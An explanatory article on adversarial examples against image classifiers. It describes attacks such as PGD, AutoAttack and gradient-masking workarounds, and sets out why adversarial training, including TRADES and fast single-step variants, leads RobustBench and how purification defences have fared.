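# Adversarial training as the leading defence against adversarial examples, and how small perturbations act inside a network

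## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-studied cases are photographs. In an example from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a pig. An attacker then shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the same classifier labels the picture an airliner.

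Adversarial training defends against such inputs by training the network on images that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. Researchers widely regard it as the strongest empirical defence in image classification. It is called empirical because the evidence for it comes from failed attacks rather than a proof.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of layers, each a fairly simple function:

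f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

The layer f_1 takes the image, f_2 takes the output of f_1, and so on up to layer L. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations with one for every position. For example, a channel near the input might have large values wherever the image has a vertical edge. *CIFS* (2021), a paper on channels and robustness, examines networks that end by averaging each channel over all positions and feeding the averages to a final linear layer.

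That last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Training also requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which converts the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), and takes −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If the logits shift to 3, 3.5 and 1, its probability falls to 0.36, the loss rises to 1.02, and the network wrongly predicts the second class.

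The gradient of the loss describes how fast the loss rises or falls as each number feeding into it changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues explain that an attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The same software computes both gradients, so an attacker who has the network needs no special tools.

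Most of the experiments on this subject use two collections of images. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes an image as a list of 3,072 one-byte numbers. ImageNet, in its standard form, has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It is closer to practical use, but experiments on it take far more computation, which is why so much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

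### What counts as a small change

Take an image x that the network classifies correctly as y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which

argmax_k f(x + δ)_k ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel value still in its legal range. The vector δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in essentially this form. Some attackers also want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), but for measuring a defence any wrong label will do.

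The bars around δ denote a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers, and most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, max |δ_i|. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more.

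The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the file format discards anything finer. With a budget of 8/255, each value can move eight steps either way, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

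Norms only roughly measure whether two pictures look the same to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees makes a large change in either norm, yet a person still recognises what it shows. Real attackers may also prefer putting stickers on a road sign to adding invisible noise. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend these limits because a precise limit allows a precise test, and because a network that fails even under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. A network that withstands such changes may still fail in those settings, so a good score under 8/255 does not show that it is safe in general.

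### The discovery

People were fooling classifiers before anyone tried it on deep networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for spam filters, which were linear classifiers, to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the present field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based method in the same year.

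Szegedy's group fixed a wrong label and used a standard optimiser to search for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that would produce it. Most tests today instead limit the size of the change and search for any error within that limit. The group found a change that was hard to see for every network they studied and every image they tried. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest had set off the boom in deep learning, gave the label "ostrich" to altered photographs of quite different things.

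The paper's experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Adversarial examples built for one network can also fool another. When Szegedy and colleagues fed examples built for one small network to another of a different size, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them, but it made no errors on images with somewhat larger random noise. This carry-over, called transfer, lets an attacker fool a network without having access to it.

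### What the attacker knows

Testers must specify what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be the scores for each class or only the final label. NIST also lists grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

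Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to a commercial system, but research on defences mostly assumes a white box. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the enemy knows the method. A defence that works against an attacker who knows everything also works against attackers who know less, and it doesn't fail when its details leak, as a defence that depends on secrecy would.

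### Robust accuracy, and why the measured figure is too high

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy should be the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for single-layer networks.

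Researchers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. Suppose an attack on 10,000 test images leaves 6,000 correctly classified. The other 4,000 are known failures, because either the attack found a working adversarial example or the network was wrong from the start. Each of the 6,000 may be safe, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed for a given image, but this bound is often far too pessimistic.

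An upper bound is only as good as the attack behind it, and for years each team chose and tuned its own. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices away. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes to each one only the images that have survived so far:

1. A self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps and returns to the allowed range after each. This version halves its step size when progress stalls, and it uses the cross-entropy loss.
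2. The same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that never uses gradients and gets 5,000 queries per image.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, is included because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when the logits are scaled up. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its prediction for every input unchanged, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But when the logits 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 50, 20 and 10, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes. In a computer's finite arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which gives a gradient-based attack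 no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio divides the gap between the correct logit and its largest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, then negates the result. This gives −3/4 for the original logits and −30/40, the same value, for the scaled ones.

Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence against which ordinary PGD had little success, and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate assessment of its robustness. Gradient masking is the general name for this defect, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

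AutoAttack catches many such cases, but it is a fixed procedure, and a researcher can design a defence, even unintentionally, against which all four of its attacks perform badly. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as one built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker.

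A defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020 shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack used. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which strongly suggested that the gradients were misleading. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of just once, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects that Square Attack has outperformed the gradient-based attacks.

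Adaptive attacks take skill, and the people who propose a defence are not always the best at breaking it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A robust accuracy measured only with AutoAttack therefore deserves more trust for a familiar type of defence than for a novel one.

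### RobustBench and the gap to explain

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to defended image classifiers under common rules. Its main tracks use the budgets above for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, all with a white-box attacker. To keep the scores comparable, Croce and colleagues admit only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They accept that this excludes some kinds of defence altogether, because no standard test for those kinds is reliable. If an outside or adaptive attack reduces a model's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as well. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 and 186 across four tracks.

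The last entry on that CIFAR-10 list is a network with no defence, included for comparison. It is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design, trained in the standard way on unaltered images. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 94.78% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 0.0%, so an attacker who may change each colour value by 3% of its range can make it fail on essentially every test image.

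The best entries on the leaderboard have come from variants of adversarial training, while other defences have mostly failed when properly attacked. Two questions are why this defence leads and how a change too small to see becomes large enough, after 28 layers, to reorder the logits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the largely linear behaviour of the layers, but a decade later *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) still reported "no consensus on the mechanism".

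## How does adversarial training work?

Standard training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as an optimisation problem, and nearly all later work starts from it:

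min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. D is the distribution of labelled images, and E is the average over D, or in practice over the training set. S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, for example every δ that changes no colour value by more than 8/255.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the δ that raises the loss on each image the most. The outer minimisation is training, which then adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

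If the inner maximum of the loss is below 0.69 for some image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. This is because a wrong label means the correct class has a probability of at most one half, and so a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69. Computing the exact maximum is impractical, so adversarial training approximates it with a strong attack, but this gives no guarantee.

### One training step

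The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose is PGD, with a fixed step size instead of AutoAttack's self-adjusting one. A single update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, often 128 of them.
2. Shift each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move every colour value by a fixed amount α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
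4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the legal range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
6. Feed the perturbed batch to the network with its original, correct labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the formula

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Take a colour value of 100, which can rise no higher than 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step takes it to 107. The second takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

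The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget limits each input value separately, and moving one value less does not let another move more. Training repeats the attack for every batch because perturbations that fooled the network in the previous epoch (one pass through the training images) may no longer do so. Training can also perturb hidden layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input usually works better.

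Seven small steps might stop far short of the worst perturbation. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so earlier researchers had expected the search to be intractable. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much higher ones, and this has held up fairly well. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) attacked PGD-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy of 46.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

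The update in step 6 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds here, because PGD finds approximate maxima and common networks contain functions with kinks, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

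### The step worked by hand

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might have weights w = (2, −3). It predicts +1 when the logit w·x is positive and −1 when the logit is negative. The training input x = (0.5, 0.2) has label +1, and ε is 0.1.

The clean logit is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the prediction is correct. To lower the logit, an attacker reduces the input with the positive weight and increases the one with the negative weight. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which gives the input (0.4, 0.3) and the logit 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the classifier now gets it wrong. The attack takes only one step because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the worst case always lowers the correct logit by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

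Now the update. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Its gradient with respect to w at the perturbed input is −0.525 × (0.4, 0.3), where 0.525 is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from the weights:

w ≈ (2 + 0.21, −3 + 0.16) = (2.21, −2.84)

The clean logit rises to about 0.54. The absolute weights now sum to 5.05, so the attacker can lower the logit by at most 0.505. The worst-case logit is therefore about +0.03, which is still positive, so perturbations within the budget can no longer change the label.

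A step of the same size on the unaltered input would have given w ≈ (2.20, −2.92) and a worst-case logit of about 0.004. That is also just positive, since raising the clean logit helps against attacks too. The adversarial step gains more, partly because the loss is higher at the perturbed input and so the gradient is larger. It also shrinks the second weight further, and this leaves the attacker less to exploit. In effect, adversarial training of a linear classifier minimises

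log(1 + exp(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁))).

This resembles the usual penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it can fade once the classifier is confident enough.

With only two inputs, the attacker has a modest effect. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell images of handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

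### A cheaper attack, and how it fails

Every PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. With ten steps, training runs eleven pairs of passes per batch where standard training runs one. The obvious economy is to attack in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed such an attack in 2014, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

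x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the full perturbation budget in a single step. This produces the worst-case perturbation for a linear model, but only an approximation of it for other models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on an equal mix of the loss on clean examples and the loss on FGSM examples, and one network's error on FGSM-altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes multiple smaller steps.

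On one graphics processor, Pan and Yao needed 6,954 seconds to train an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and 1,996 seconds with single-step FGSM. Because single-step training is faster, researchers kept trying to make it work, but they kept running into the same failure. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists FGSM.

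In one training run in Pan's (2026) *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights more often, and found that the fall took only about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the fall, while the cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step attack and PGD dropped from 0.82 to zero. The network had become an extreme case of gradient masking. The single-step attack used in training now perturbed images in a harmless direction, so the network was in effect training on clean images. A weak three-step attack also failed to reveal the problem, giving a robust accuracy of 86%.

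Wong and colleagues' simple remedy was to begin FGSM from a random point and stop training if accuracy under PGD collapses on a small batch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that the random start fails at larger budgets. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the adversarial examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued instead that it helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, because a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. In experiments reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

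### Two accounts of the collapse

In a backdoor attack, an attacker poisons a classifier's training data by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some images. The network learns to give a chosen label whenever the trigger appears, but behaves normally on other images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that single-step training does something similar by accident. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image's correct label, so it can contain information about that label. On their account, the network develops a separate pathway that uses this information, alongside the one that processes the image itself. The network therefore does well on FGSM examples but has no defence against attacks whose perturbations lack this information.

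They worked mostly with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. At that budget, a collapsed network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of FGSM examples, but none of the examples made with ten-step PGD. To test for a trigger, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from it. Training no longer collapsed, and the final accuracy under the same PGD attack was 33.99%. Collapsed networks also contained a few weights far from the average of their layer. Penalizing these outliers stabilized all three training runs, which had collapsed without the penalty. Fine-tuning on clean images, a standard way of removing backdoors, also restored collapsed networks, though the collapse tended to return.

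This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Penalties with quite different rationales also prevent the collapse, so a penalty's success is weak evidence for any particular cause. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that, after the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlap almost completely, so any class-specific trigger must be a small part of the perturbation. They accept this for one of the two training methods they studied, and describe the collapse as a weak-trigger version of the backdoor effect.

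Pan's explanation, published in November 2026, concerns the network's weights rather than the image features it uses. Pan measured training loss and robustness to PGD at steps along the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights from the same run. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, training can do little to correct the weights once they begin to drift. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, which suggested resetting the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points.

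The reset prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs when added to a stronger single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs. Pan calculates that with so few runs, the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Nobody has yet tested the two accounts against each other, but both may be right, since Pan describes how the weights reach the collapsed state and Zhao and colleagues describe what the network does once it is there.

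The best single-step methods now avoid the collapse in most settings by choosing better starting points or by penalising differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, these methods came within about half a percentage point of the best PGD training in a third to half the time. Some still broke down on datasets with more classes, and multi-step PGD remains the usual choice when robustness matters more than training time.

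### TRADES and its relatives

The min-max objective does not measure how well the network classifies unaltered images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, the share of images on which an attacker can succeed, into the sum of a clean error and a boundary error. The clean error counts images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error counts images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where the label changes.

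"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an artificial example in which accuracy on clean inputs and robustness conflict completely. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes over successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a clean error of 0%. But its robust error is 100%, because every input lies within ε of a boundary and a perturbation of that size can push it into the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust despite being less accurate.

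Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_(x′) L(f(x), f(x′)), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

(The original has 1/λ in place of β.) The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which trains the network for clean accuracy. The second measures how much the network's output differs between the unaltered image and the perturbed one. Most implementations use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Lowering this term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. PGD again finds x′, but it starts from a tiny random shift, because at x itself the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero.

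The number β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. The returns diminish as β grows. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised robust accuracy by about eighteen, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about five points and raised robust accuracy by about six. The second term does not use the label y, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

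MART, another common variant, also trains on both clean and adversarial examples, and puts extra weight on images the network misclassifies even without an attack (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*).

Adversarial weight perturbation addresses robust overfitting, which develops more slowly than the sudden collapse of single-step training. The loss on adversarial examples keeps falling for training images but begins to rise for test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that networks whose robustness carries over better to new images tend to sit in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the adversarial loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced a way to seek such regions.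 Before each update, the method shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, by an amount proportional to the size of each layer's weights. Training then lowers the loss at that shifted point.

### A current recipe

Many of the strongest CIFAR-10 models follow the recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) adopted it with small changes. The recipe trains wide convolutional networks using the TRADES loss with β = 5. The attack takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Gonçalves and colleagues were still using these attack settings in 2026.

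The recipe keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model. After each update, the new average is 0.995 times the old one plus 0.005 times the current weights, so it mainly reflects the last few hundred updates. Averaging adds almost no computation and can make the model much more robust. When Pan and Yao added a slower-moving average to ordinary PGD training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.33% to 50.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%.

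Most of the training images are synthetic. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They generated pictures for each class separately, so every picture came with a label. For their smallest synthetic set, they generated five million images and kept the fifth of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. With that set, an epoch still contains 50,000 images, 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so it takes no longer than before. The best results, however, came from much longer training on tens of millions of images. Wang and colleagues found that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) still uses this approach, combining TRADES with images from the same type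 of generator.

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated how much compute one update takes under this recipe, using a forward pass as the unit. An ordinary update takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Each step of the attack takes about two, one for the forward pass and one for a backward pass that computes gradients only for the image, so ten steps take 20. Computing the network's output on the clean image, which TRADES uses as its reference, adds one more, bringing the search for the perturbation to 21 units. The loss then needs two forward passes, one clean and one perturbed, and the backward pass through both takes four units. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

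## Why is adversarial training called the most effective defence?

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026), a paper on black-box attacks, says adversarial training methods "offer the strongest empirical robustness". *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which proposes a rival to adversarial training, still calls it "the dominant empirical defense".

The claim that adversarial training is the most effective defence concerns only empirical robustness, and the evidence comes from image classifiers facing norm-bounded changes by a white-box attacker. The claim could still hold if another defence offered a proof of robustness, needed less compute or handled rotated images better. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) accept that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks, but object that it scales poorly to large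 models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

Within those limits, much of the case for adversarial training is that other defences have failed.

### The record of broken defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they and Athalye examined nine defences from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

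The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The second kept only 15% at half that budget, where the Mądry network kept over 70%, but it held up because its designers had tested it properly and made only modest claims for it.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that failed, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone.

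Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing in several of the thirteen defences they broke in 2020. For example, ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. In its designers' own test, it kept 35% accuracy with standard training and 50% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 15% and 32% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions. The same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net probably does worse because its designers trained it against an attack too weak to find the worst perturbations. Adversarial training relies on a strong attack during training, and a component that hinders other attacks can weaken that one too.

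Most of the thirteen defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had picked them to cover different ideas, including detectors, ensembles, randomised networks and new loss functions, so the failures do not come from one bad approach. The team concludes only that nobody had yet shown the worth of the underlying techniques with a strong attack, not that the techniques are worthless. These failures are a good reason to distrust a new defence until outsiders have attacked it, but they don't prove that every alternative to adversarial training must fail.

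### Gradient masking and its warning signs

The masked gradients behind the 2018 failures came about in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues describe a remedy for each.

Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in thermometer encoding. The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward pass, but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessing step g returns something close to the original image, the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

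∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Other defences are random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws:

∇_x E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇_x f(t_i(x))

Here t_1 to t_n are random samples of the transformation that the defence applies.

Defences that run a long loop on the input before classifying it can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow very large as it passes back through the steps. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged.

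Designers often mask gradients without meaning to, so Athalye and colleagues list signs to look for:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
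- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

In each case, an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom does no better than one with less. This suggests that the attack is failing rather than that the defence works. The list may miss some cases. Mądry and colleagues had run all these checks on their own network, and it passed.

### What RobustBench can and cannot settle

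As of April 2026, the top ten entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 8/255 all use adversarial training. Six are adversarially trained networks. The other four add to such a network either an operator that alters its activations or a second, more accurate classifier whose outputs they mix with its own. Four published defences that rely on other changes to training are at the bottom of the table, just above the undefended network. Their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to 1.35%.

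Additions to an adversarially trained network do not always help. One entry attaches a block meant to pull perturbed images back to a stable state. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% on adversarial examples built for the underlying network, which scores 66.56% without the block. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the same kind of block on another network and found that it also lowered robust accuracy, from 53.69% to 49.28%.

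But the table leaves out some of the main competitors. Its rules against randomness and optimisation loops exclude most purification methods, which clean up an image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, though they allow defences that come with a proof. RobustBench therefore shows that adversarial training beats the other defences that fit its rules, but not how it compares with purification.

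### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, does this with a diffusion model. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation but leaves the subject of the picture visible. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the compromise, since too little noise preserves the perturbation and too much destroys the subject. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the method does not depend on any particular norm.

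The paper on DiffPure, a purification defence, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists no adversarially trained network from 2022 or earlier above 66.56%, so purification appeared to have overtaken adversarial training.

The lead disappeared once other researchers computed the gradients properly. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers had used a numerical approximation. Lee and Kim replaced the denoising process with a shorter one that they could differentiate directly, then attacked with PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% under the original approximation to 46.84% under their attack. Another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024) reports a separate test of DiffPure that used the full gradient and found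 a similar robust accuracy of 45.83%.

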